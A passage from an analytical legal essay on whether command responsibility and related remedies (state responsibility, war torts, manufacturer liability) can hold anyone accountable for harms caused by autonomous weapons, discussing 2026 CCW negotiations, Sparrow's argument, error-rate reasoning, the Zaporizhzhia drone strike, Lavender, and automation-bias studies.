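The command language lasted through several more drafts. At the March 2026 session, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), told delegates that chains of command "will and must always be human" and that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes the chair's April summary, which still called for a "responsible chain of command and control". The July draft of the final report contained a similar phrase, and Human Rights Watch's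 *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, urged states to keep it.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, after heavy cuts on the last day. The *Washington Post* reported that American and Russian diplomats had pushed the cuts through in a closed meeting. According to Tan Jingjing's (2026) summary of the investigation for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, the cuts removed requirements that the weapons operate predictably and reliably, that states consider ethics when using them, and that humans review targets identified by AI before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reports the removal of the human review requirement.

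Miller's model could still work without human review of each target, since he thinks commanders can often control a weapon by other means. The loss of the predictability and reliability requirements is more damaging, because a commander can hardly understand a weapon's limits if its behaviour is unpredictable. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called these requirements essential to meaningful human control.

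Tan's list of deletions does not include the chain of command, but the list is incomplete, so the phrase may have been deleted. At a meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair said that the adopted elements still covered control, human judgment, responsibility and accountability. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

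Even the surviving language may have little legal force. According to a United Nations transcript of the 4 September session, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond the existing law of war. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations.

The United States and Russia also hold that existing law is sufficient, bdnews24 (2026) reported in March. This is close to the weapon view, and the American delegation has long said that humans cannot delegate their responsibility to machines. But the delegation has opposed fixed wording on human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Russia told the September meeting that human control was important and that each state should decide what form it takes. One can believe that commanders already answer for their weapons and still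 want states to agree on what commanders must do before launching one, as Miller roughly does.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The next decision was up to the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November. Nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating binding rules, according to a news summary reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

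*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. It began the week as a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning on 21 November, it was a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and did not specify whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and the states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

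The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported that the experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the new mandate a significant step forward. Løvold thinks the mandate gives Russia and the United States a veto over any binding rules. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, as the states did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

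A treaty like the December draft would not by itself have provided grounds to convict the surprised commander. The draft defined no new crime and required states to ensure that individuals were accountable under the law that already applied to them.

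## The view that the doctrine cannot reach machines

Some writers conclude from cases like that of the surprised commander that command responsibility cannot deal with autonomous weapons at all. Most of them still want someone to answer for the deaths, but they favor a ban, or payments by states and manufacturers. Spadaro bases her objection on the wording of the treaties. An older, philosophical objection would apply however the treaties were amended.

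### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misread the scene. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that the killing would frighten other enemy troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes trial, and Sparrow asks whom we should try instead. His argument runs as follows:

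1. A war can be just only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin.
2. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have told the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and then the army takes on that risk. A weapon that learns will also make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
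3. The commander accepted a risk when he launched the weapon, as an artillery officer does when he fires a shell that may land off target. But a shell does not choose where to land. The more the weapon really chooses its targets, the less his orders determine what it does, until it is no longer fair to blame him.
4. Blaming the machine makes sense only if we can punish it, so it would have to be capable of suffering that moves us as human suffering does. Such a machine would be a moral person. Its destruction would trouble us as much as a soldier's death, which defeats the purpose of building it.
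5. Nobody can fairly answer for the deaths, so it is unethical to use the weapon.

Sparrow was writing about future weapons. He thought the weapons of 2007 were still similar enough to artillery for the officer in charge to be responsible.

Sparrow writes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for its actions. His premise is that nobody can fairly answer for a choice he did not control. Command responsibility conflicts with that premise. Soldiers are far more autonomous than any existing weapon, and their captain can still go to prison for failing to stop them. The captain needs only the power to prevent or punish their crimes, which he can have even though they make their own decisions. Taken literally, Sparrow's claim would acquit every commander whose soldiers murdered prisoners without orders.

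Sparrow could reply that the captain answers only for his own failure to supervise, not for the murders. The Halilović judges took this view, and it is reasonable. But by the same reasoning, a commander who ignores warnings about a machine may also be to blame. Sparrow's argument then applies only to a commander who took proper care, whom command responsibility would acquit anyway.

Sparrow is still right that the two cases differ. We can blame soldiers who murder prisoners under a careful captain, but if the captain's machine kills the prisoners, there may be nobody to blame. Sparrow accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault, and he objects only to weapons that *typically* leave nobody to blame. His conclusion therefore depends partly on how often such weapons fail when careful people use them, which is close to Heller's question about the size of the gap.

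Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who choose whom to shoot but are too young to bear full responsibility for it. The law can still punish those who use child soldiers, however. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to use children under fifteen in combat, and in 2012 the ICC convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of doing so. The prosecutor did not have to show that any child had committed a crime. States could likewise prohibit some autonomous weapons and punish whoever uses them.

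### The elements one by one

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, calls for a ban of this kind, partly because command responsibility would usually fail. It likens the weapon to a subordinate soldier and tests the elements of the doctrine. Besides the objection that a machine cannot commit the underlying crime, it finds problems with knowledge, prevention and punishment, and effective control.

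A commander would actually know of an attack beforehand only if the weapon reported its target first. If he could then review and veto each strike, the weapon would not be fully autonomous in the sense that concerns Human Rights Watch. Otherwise the prosecution has to rely on earlier warnings, and it is unclear what would count as one. An unlawful attack by one robot may or may not put commanders on notice about every robot with the same software. It is also uncertain whether a robot's mistaking a civilian for a fighter warns them that it may misjudge proportionality too, though the Krnojelac judgment, which distinguished beatings from torture, suggests that it often does not.

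Human Rights Watch applies the Yugoslavia tribunal's notice test here, which may understate the doctrine's strength at the International Criminal Court, where a commander may have to inquire even without warning.

Nobody can punish a robot, so only the commander's duty to prevent remains. Prevention may be difficult because the weapon could strike before anyone can interrupt it, and only specialists might be able to reprogram it. Human Rights Watch also worries that judges who know little about software will hesitate to question a commander who says the attack was unforeseeable. It concedes in a footnote that the commander could have prevented the attack by not deploying the weapon, but replies that holding back when no crime was foreseeable would defeat the point of having the weapon. That reply does not help a commander who had reason to foresee a crime. A commander may also lose effective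 control because of a lost communications link or a programming error, and he is not liable for what the weapon does while he lacks control.

*Mind the Gap* is strongest on the period before anyone has had a warning. If a soldier unexpectedly murders a civilian, a prosecutor can charge the soldier even if his commander is innocent. But if a weapon makes an unlawful attack that nobody foresaw, there is no one to charge, and the weapon may repeat the attack several times before its commander knows enough to have a duty to stop it.

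Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) go further in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, arguing that an autonomous cyber weapon acting at machine speed may produce no information that could warn a commander before the harm is done. Since the commander's liability depends on such information, they conclude that the doctrine "deepens rather than resolves" the lack of accountability.

Some of the support for this view is weak. Its proponents rely on the Blaškić remark about risk, "however low", which concerned ordering crimes, though they acknowledge that the Rome Statute's test for commanders is broader. Speed removes only the warnings that would have come during the attack, and the colonel had heard about his program's fault a week earlier. When the doctrine does not reach a commander, he is no less accountable than he would have been without it. The doctrine could make matters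 worse if governments cite it as proof that someone is always responsible, but the governments would be at fault for that.

Malik and colleagues propose that a government notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous cyber operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. The government would describe the targets and foreseeable side effects, and confirm that someone had assessed proportionality. The committee could question the reviewers in private and publish a redacted summary. A criminal trial cannot provide this kind of scrutiny because it can happen only after a crime. But the committee could not punish or compensate anyone, and a fast program might finish well within the 72 hours. At most one of the six oversight bodies the paper examines could lawfully receive such a notice today.

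Causation is another difficulty. Acquaviva (2023), in *Crimes without Humanity?*, observes that it is increasingly hard to connect a person's conduct to the harm, for example when the drones in a swarm coordinate with each other without a central controller. Article 28 presupposes human subordinates, as Spadaro argues, and covers only crimes that result from the superior's failure to exercise control. Even if a court accepted the swarm as a subordinate, the prosecutor might have to show that better supervision would have made a difference. Acquaviva thinks that criminal law may help set standards for judging such cases afterwards, but that new legal frameworks are also needed. Zamani also finds that international criminal law assumes human agents with intent, knowledge and control, but concludes that command responsibility and the other forms of liability must evolve.

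### State responsibility

The remedy that needs the least new law is to hold the state responsible for what its armed forces do. Under rules the International Law Commission, a United Nations body, codified in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is legally its own and breaches its international obligations. The army is an organ of the state, so the colonel's decision to release the program counts as the state's act. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, stresses that nobody has to prove the colonel guilty of anything. For a breach, the state must make full reparation, which can include money and an apology.

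This provides a remedy even when the colonel lacked criminal intent or investigators cannot tell which programmer made the mistake. But nobody goes to prison. The patients' families have no claim of their own under international law and usually depend on their government to bring one.

There also has to be a breach. Pacholska gives the example of villagers who flee an attack after dark, carrying machetes to protect themselves, and approach a military base. Its automated defence system identifies them as a threat, and they ignore the warnings. The commander asks human sentries to check, they say the group looks hostile, and he authorises fire. If he could not have done more to verify the target, Pacholska thinks he made an honest and reasonable mistake, which arguably does not violate the ban on attacking civilians. The state would then owe the survivors nothing. She cites a commission that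 in 2005 declined to hold Eritrea responsible for shelling damage to civilian property in Ethiopia, because the evidence did not show that Eritrea had meant to hit civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully.

If the system had fired without any human check, Pacholska would hold the state responsible, because the commander used a weapon that did not do everything feasible to verify its targets. She worries this could be unfair to a commander whose weapon had passed its legal review and worked in similar conditions. She therefore suggests that a state could treat future, fully autonomous weapons as its agents, so that their conduct would count directly as the state's.

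This suggestion, which she presents as a proposal for new law, fits awkwardly with her account of mistakes. If an honest and reasonable mistake is not a breach, someone has to decide what counts as a reasonable mistake by a machine, and a machine that intends nothing may never commit a breach.

### War torts and strict liability

A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, such as causing a car accident by careless driving. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, proposes an international equivalent, the war tort, which would make a state pay for a serious violation of the law of war whether or not any individual is guilty of a crime. In one of her examples, an autonomous naval weapon patrolling for enemy warships sinks a cruise ship, although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly.

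Crootof argues that a state should be strictly liable for its autonomous weapons, so that it pays for the harm they do even if everyone involved was careful. Unlike the strict criminal liability that Williams and Westlake propose, this would not put anyone in prison. Victims would not need to find a careless officer or understand the software. Crootof also argues that states are best placed to make the weapons safer and have enough money to pay.

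She tests the idea on Iran Air Flight 655, which the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By her account, the ship's Aegis combat system labelled the airliner as a fighter, and the crew authorised it to fire despite data suggesting the aircraft was no threat. In 1996 the United States settled Iran's case at the International Court of Justice by agreeing to pay the families $61.8 million. It never admitted fault, and the navy did not publicly punish anyone. According to Human Rights Watch, relatives who sued in American courts lost because both the government and the weapon's manufacturer were immune from claims over combat.

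Crootof notes that the United States had offered compensation shortly after the attack but would not accept Iran's description of it as a crime. She thinks states might welcome a category that lets them take responsibility without moral blame. This is plausible, but war torts give up the prohibition that comes with criminal law. Crootof quotes the legal scholar John Coffee's remark that "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits", and a rich government may decide that it can afford the price. Human Rights Watch rejected no-fault compensation for autonomous weapons partly because it assigns no blame and does little to deter. It also doubted that many governments would agree to such a scheme.

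Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but Crootof's definition still requires a violation. If Pacholska is right about honest mistakes, the villagers at the base might get nothing. In a later article, also called *War Torts* (2022), Crootof would remove this limit by making states pay for lawful acts that harm civilians too. That would be a large change. Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026) observe in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* that international law often does not require a state to pay anything for the innocent civilians it kills.

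In *Avoid or compensate?*, Ronen expects a rule close to strict liability to disrupt the balance of interests in the law of war. One risk is that an army would pay the same amount for a lawful strike as for an unlawful one, so the payment would not show that anyone had done wrong. But it is hard to see why a family should go uncompensated merely because the attack was lawful. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) argues that states' near-blanket immunity from such claims is a policy choice that legal theory does not require, and if that is right, governments could give it up.

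### Liability for manufacturers

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls for enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them. He wrote in November, a few months after a Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. He complained that the text before that month's Review Conference gave technology companies no responsibility, even though they keep their commercial secrets from public scrutiny.

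Suing the manufacturer could reach the people best able to correct a fault in every copy of the software, which convicting one commander would not do. It might also reveal hidden test results. But Castellanos-Jankiewicz does not explain how the liability would work, and Human Rights Watch describes serious obstacles in American law. A military contractor is generally immune if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them and the company did not hide a danger it knew about. A separate immunity covers combat.

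Even without immunity, the victims would have to prove that the weapon was defective. Civilian deaths alone would not prove this, because the law of war permits some incidental deaths and the weapon may have worked as intended. A new treaty or statute would have to address both immunity and the burden of proof, perhaps by making the manufacturer strictly liable.

The manufacturer is also not always the right defendant. Sparrow points out that a company that discloses a weapon's limits can say the army accepted them. If the contractor told the colonel's army that the program confused hospitals with air defences, most of the blame belongs to whoever released it anyway. Company liability, like war torts, would also usually lead to a payment instead of a personal conviction.

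### Compensation alongside punishment

Supporters of command responsibility can accept all these remedies and still want to prosecute the colonel. If a drunk driver kills someone, the family can sue him and the state can imprison him. Crootof herself says that war torts and war crimes would overlap while serving different aims. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, likewise thinks relying only on prosecutions, which come after the suffering, is a poor strategy, and wants state responsibility to complement them.

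This reply is correct, so the case for compensation is not a case against extending command responsibility. Crootof argues against extending it on separate grounds. She thinks most proposals to apply the doctrine to machines amount to making negligence a war crime. Fatal accidents are common in war, so if carelessness were enough, she argues, every commander would be a criminal, and prosecutions would look political or never happen. She also doubts that such a rule could stay limited to autonomous weapons, since it's hard to explain why the same carelessness with an ordinary missile should go unpunished.

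"Every commander" is an exaggeration. Article 28 already applies a negligence test to commanders of human soldiers, and few of them have gone to prison. But one reason is that the article applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. Some supporters of digital subordinates propose dropping that requirement, and many more accidents could then lead to a prosecution. A law limited to serious carelessness would answer much of Crootof's objection and still cover the colonel.

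The two remedies could also conflict. If states pay more readily when payment does not imply a crime, a government may refuse to pay when it expects a prosecutor to use the payment as evidence. A treaty could reduce this problem by stating that payment is not an admission of guilt.

None of this would satisfy Sparrow or Human Rights Watch when a careful commander's weapon does something nobody foresaw. A war torts regime could fully compensate the victims' families, but there would still be nobody to blame for the deaths. If every such death requires someone to blame, the only adequate remedy is not to use the weapon.

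## What a superior can know about a system nobody can fully explain

How often nobody can be blamed for an AI system's failure depends largely on what commanders can know beforehand. Almost any commander who uses such a system knows that it sometimes makes mistakes. People disagree about whether this counts as knowing, or having reason to know, of the mistake that later kills someone.

A commander may know that a drone sometimes mistakes buses for army trucks without knowing that it is about to attack a particular bus. The Yugoslavia tribunal treated alarming information about crimes of the same kind as enough to put a superior on notice.

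A commander can also know how often a system has failed, and in what conditions, without knowing why. Engineers train most modern AI systems on examples instead of writing rules, so the reasons for a failure can be very hard to find. Scharf and Bazzy write that even specially trained operators may struggle to see why a targeting system made a recommendation.

Commanders have always relied on people whose reasoning they could not inspect. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Intercepted radio messages, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close. He let his men fire at what turned out to be the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He took responsibility at once, although it is hard to see what should have warned him.

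Not knowing why a system fails matters most when conditions change. A captain who moves his platoon from the countryside to a city can guess how his soldiers will react, because he understands people. He lacks that understanding of software, which may handle a difficult scene well and then fail on one a child could interpret.

Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, imagines an autonomous weapon that has fought in the Caucasus, where snipers often used houses with certain features. American officers later deploy it in Sana'a, Yemen, where it fires at a house with those features and kills ten civilians. Soldiers who knew the street would have realised that glare from a glass building made the house a poor place for a sniper. Scherer argues that to foresee the attack, the officers would have needed to understand both how this model learns and what this particular machine had learned.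 Without that understanding, he thinks, a court could hardly say they should have known the attack would happen.

Scherer seems to ask for more foresight than the law does. The officers could have found out that the weapon had learned in another war, and asked whether anyone had tested it in Sana'a. They did not need to know what it had learned about houses. They might still escape liability under the notice test, because their earlier missions with the same model had gone well. An army can avoid part of Scherer's problem by not letting weapons learn in the field, so that every machine with the same version of the software has the same training.

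### One error in 200 engagements

Suppose a brigadier has drones that attack military trucks. On average, they attack a civilian truck by mistake once in every 200 engagements, and the risk is the same and independent in each engagement. The chance of at least one error in *n* engagements is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is about 18% over 40 engagements and about 87% over 400. Over 400 engagements, the brigadier should expect two errors. But in any single engagement, the chance that a drone will not make this mistake is still 99.5%.

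To isolate the question of knowledge, this example assumes that the law treats the drone as a subordinate and its attack on a civilian truck as an underlying crime, though existing law probably does not. For three points in time, the table shows whether the brigadier had the required knowledge of the next mistaken attack.

| Test | Before the first error | After the first error | After a software update |
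|---|---|---|---|
| He actually knew | Not met | Not met, unless he knows the same situation is about to recur | Not met |
| He had reason to know | Arguable, if he has seen the test results | Probably met if the error suggests a cause or a higher error rate | Probably met if he knows that the old tests no longer apply |
| He should have known | Met if proper inquiry would have revealed the danger | Met if an investigation would have revealed the danger | Met if new tests would have revealed the danger |

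Over 4,000 engagements, at least one error is virtually certain. This is better evidence that the brigadier should have taken precautions than that he knew of a crime. A prosecutor might argue that he actually knew, but an artillery general also knows that some of his shells will hit houses during a long campaign, and few people would say that he therefore knew of a crime.

Before the first error, the main dispute is whether a rate of one in 200 is alarming enough to require further inquiry. That depends partly on the alternative. If human pilots attack the wrong truck once in 50 engagements, using the drones may itself be a precaution, as Miller suggests. The brigadier should still ask what went wrong in the tests. If the drones mistook water tankers for fuel tankers, he can keep them away from places where water tankers are common. But if nobody can explain the errors, he can't tell which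 roads to keep the drones away from.

He should also ask how many tests the error rate is based on. If there was one error in 200 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 8,000 to one in 36. At the high end of that range, the chance of at least one error in 40 engagements is about two in three instead of 18%.

If the errors are independent and the brigadier already knew the error rate, he learns nothing new about the next engagement from the first error. Miller and Spadaro would say that this error puts everyone on notice, but the brigadier was already on notice from the test report, to the extent that an error rate of one in 200 is alarming.

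The first error matters because real errors are often related. Drones with the same software are likely to make the same mistake about the same kind of truck, so the brigadier needs to find out what the drone's sensors detected. A second error within the first 40 engagements would be more worrying. If the true rate were one in 200, the chance of two or more errors that early would be less than 2%, so he should suspect that the tests were unrepresentative.

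A software update can make the old track record unreliable. Retraining the drones to recognise water tankers might make them worse at recognising ambulances, and if nobody understands how the software works, nobody can rule this out by reading the code. Testers would need about 600 engagements without an error to be 95% confident that the new error rate is no worse than one in 200. A brigade at war can't run that many, but a testing centre might be able to in simulation.

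The brigadier may not know that the software has changed. His ignorance could protect him under the notice test, unless a court decided that the information was available to him. Under the "should have known" test, the prosecution could argue that a diligent commander would have insisted on being told. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, suggests requiring a new legal review when someone updates, retrains or replaces the model behind a decision-support system. It also suggests that units flag recommendations from a recently updated model. The flag would warn the commander and leave a record that he was warned.

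### Is the standard impossible to meet?

In *AI Enabled Weapons*, Jenks and Roff argue that commanders can no longer meet the "should have known" standard once AI-enabled systems carry out tasks in a mission. The standard requires a commander to stay aware of what his subordinates are doing so that he can spot signs of a coming violation. They would replace the standard with a test of reasonableness and shift much of the duty to the people who review and buy weapons.

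Under Jenks and Roff's proposal, if an approved weapon's violations were objectively foreseeable, acquisition officials, not the commander, would face criminal liability. States would also have to teach officers in what circumstances and at what level of risk they may use a system. Jenks and Roff think this training must be widespread enough to establish what a reasonable officer would do, because otherwise a commander's peers cannot judge his decision.

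A court should acquit a commander who could not have found out about the danger. "Impossible to meet" is therefore misleading, at least if it means that commanders would be convicted whatever they did. Opacity instead mostly makes cases harder to prosecute, which may still be bad for the victims.

Shifting liability towards testers makes practical sense. They have more time than the brigadier and are better placed to run hundreds of trials, and most of what he knows about the drones comes from them. But making them liable instead of the commander goes too far. If they warned him about water tankers and he sent the drones to a water depot anyway, he should share the blame. And if the testers could not have foreseen the failure either, Jenks and Roff's proposal leaves nobody liable.

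The duty to seek information counts against Roff's view. The ICC's pre-trial judges in Bemba thought it applied even to a commander who had received no warning. The brigadier cannot learn in advance exactly how the software will fail, but he can ask where it was tested, what it got wrong and when it was last changed. If he gets no answers, he has learned that nobody knows how dangerous the weapon is.

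The article on The Cove describes a hypothetical officer with ninety seconds to act on a recommendation from an allied country's model, which he did not build or review and cannot fully audit. He can learn very little in that time, so a court applying "should have known" would need to look at the preceding months, when he or his superiors could have found out how the model performed.

Some people would go further and say that a commander is at fault simply for fielding a system without adequate tests, which is close to Dunlap's standard. A prosecutor would then only have to show that the commander did this, and would not have to explain how the software works.

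Under the "should have known" standard of command responsibility, however, failing to test matters only if tests would have revealed the danger. A trial of 40 engagements would miss the brigadier's problem about 82% of the time, while a trial of 600 would produce at least one error about 95% of the time. So whether he should have known depends on how much testing the law requires, which no court has decided. If lawmakers want to punish people for fielding untested weapons even when tests would have found nothing, they need to create a separate offence.

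### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to the gas station. Near its destination it selected an exact target on its own, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise.

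This account comes from Ukrainian officials and from experts who examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their reasons for thinking the drone was autonomous. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, with unencrypted terrain images and code showing what the drones would attack. Meduza notes that the *Times* article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians, although reporters saw two similar drones.

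Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim." But if the Ukrainian account is right, they also selected a particular gas station. The drone was apparently heading for the kind of object its makers had trained it to hit and failed to get around a building, rather than mistaking a civilian object for a military one.

Intentionally attacking a civilian object is a war crime under the Rome Statute, even if the attacker does not choose a victim. A gas station that supplies military vehicles can be a lawful target, so a court would have to establish who used this one. Local air defence officials told Kramer that while testing these drones, Russia had been aiming at civilian objects, such as fuel pumps and propane tanks, and at military recruitment centres. If they are right, the operators' superior could face ordinary command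 responsibility for the operators' crime.

The system's opacity would be a weak defence for him. According to Ukraine, Russia had been testing autonomous drones in the city since May, so by July he may have had two months to find out what his crews were aiming at. The crews probably could not watch the attack without a radio link, but Ukraine's emergency service published a photograph of the aftermath. It is not publicly clear who this superior was or what he knew. It would be easy to prove actual knowledge if he had approved the gas station as a target, or notice if he had received reports of earlier attacks on similar places.

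The deaths are harder to attribute to him if the gas station was a lawful target. The prosecution might then need to show that he knew the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive, and the drone's record of crashing into buildings would matter. Someone testing a weapon over a populated city has a particularly poor excuse for lacking that record, because he could have tested it elsewhere first.

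Castellanos-Jankiewicz's argument works better for drones that search a wide area. He describes an earlier attack near Bakhmut, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants. The drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". A commander who expects that result needs to know whether there are civilians in the area, not which target the software will select. If he cannot find out, he has a strong reason not to launch.

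### Lavender

The main issue with Lavender, the Israeli military's system in Gaza, is what commanders did about an error rate they reportedly knew. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. According to Longreads's summary (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists and did not require them to check why it had marked someone or examine the raw intelligence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, adds that there was no sign of a process to correct the model while it was in use.

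The Israeli army (IDF) disputes this. On its website, it calls it "completely false" that Lavender autonomously selects targets or that the army uses it to strike targets unlawfully. The IDF told the *Guardian* that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and that the army had no AI system that predicted whether someone was a terrorist. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. Fortune (2024) could not verify the unnamed officers' accounts.

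*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives a third version. Citing later *Washington Post* reporting, it concludes that the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. It argues that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that human commanders had accepted. This would not necessarily help the commanders, because it suggests that somebody decided how much error to tolerate.

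If the 10% figure is right, it is 20 times the brigadier's error rate. At that rate, if errors are independent, a list of seven names is more likely than not to contain at least one mistake. If the rate applied to the entire reported list of 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. The 3,700 figure is not an estimate of how many people the army wrongly killed, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list and analysts may have removed some mistakes.

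On Abraham's account, a superior who knew the error rate and required no real check had reason to know that his subordinates would attack people who were not fighters. The notice test does not require him to have known how Lavender calculated its scores or which names were wrong. On the army's account, he could reasonably expect analysts to catch many of the errors, unless he had information that they were ignoring the directives.

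The underlying crime might be the harder element to prove. An analyst who approved a name may have believed that the man was a Hamas fighter. If he knew there was a one in ten chance that he was wrong and did not check, he may have been reckless, but recklessness would probably not be enough to convict him or his superior at the ICC, as with Spadaro's operator. Under Additional Protocol I, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but lawyers disagree about how much doubt is necessary.

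### Do people check what the machine tells them?

Much of the dispute over Lavender is about whether human reviewers would catch its mistakes. Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's advice "automation bias" and undue reluctance to follow it "algorithm aversion." If automation bias is strong, a superior cannot assume that human approval of each target is much of a safeguard. Recent experiments on military personnel mostly find less automation bias than critics of AI targeting expect.

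Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same experiment in nine countries in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

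In the easier rounds, cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. The total number of trials behind these percentages appears to include those in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

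They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 44% to 45% of trials. This probably overstates the distrust. Judging by the number of trials, the figure seems to include cases where the participant and the AI agreed from the start, so someone who kept a correct answer may have been counted as rejecting the advice.

The finding most relevant to superiors may be that cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained (8.5% of cases) than when testing was described as still under way (4.6%). The description made little difference to the public. So it may help to give officers test results, even if nobody can explain how the system works.

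*Black Box Warfare*, a larger study that comes closer to the Lavender case, describes two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a realistic replica of a targeting system. Schneier (2026) reproduces its abstract in *AI for Military Support*, and Shereshevsky (2026), who did the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports on it in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

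These results are some evidence that soldiers don't simply approve whatever a machine recommends. But being more willing to approve strikes is an improvement only if the recommendations are good. A detailed explanation could also make a bad recommendation more persuasive.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment in which 81 officer cadets in Australia watched video clips and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those an AI system might produce, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference. However, the sample was small, and the researchers had warned the cadets that the labels could be wrong. The cadets could also see whether someone was holding a rifle or a camera, whereas an analyst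 usually can't see whether a man belongs to Hamas.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks similar to their real jobs, perhaps because they had more reason to check the advice. That is encouraging for trained analysts, but an analyst reviewing an eightieth name in one night may have less reason to check than a volunteer in a short experiment.

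None of these experiments reproduces months of war, pressure to produce targets or a superior who rewards speed. They also don't cover mistakes that no reviewer could catch. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes between a commander who sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends, and a commander whose options have narrowed before he realises there is a choice. In the second case, even a sceptical commander may not know which options he is missing.

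It can be hard to establish whether the system or its crew made the mistake, even decades later. Crootof writes that the *Vincennes*'s Aegis system mislabelled the Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft and that the crew rejected the identification, which would make the disaster an example of algorithm aversion.

For a particular superior, general research on automation bias is weak evidence, since the tribunals required information about his own subordinates. He could get better evidence from his own unit by having staff add known false targets to the list, stop any strike on them, and record how often analysts approve them. Airports test security staff in a similar way by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. He could also look at how long analysts spend on each target and how many they reject. If they spend twenty seconds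 on each target and approve almost all of them, those records would give him reason to know that the human check was failing.

### What evidence would settle the question

The disagreement between Roff and those who emphasise the duty to seek information is partly empirical. Commanders can usually know enough for command responsibility to make sense if most failures in war resemble ones that appeared in testing, or that reasonable testing would have revealed. But if most failures are new, even diligent commanders will rarely foresee them, and a "should have known" test will rarely lead to a conviction.

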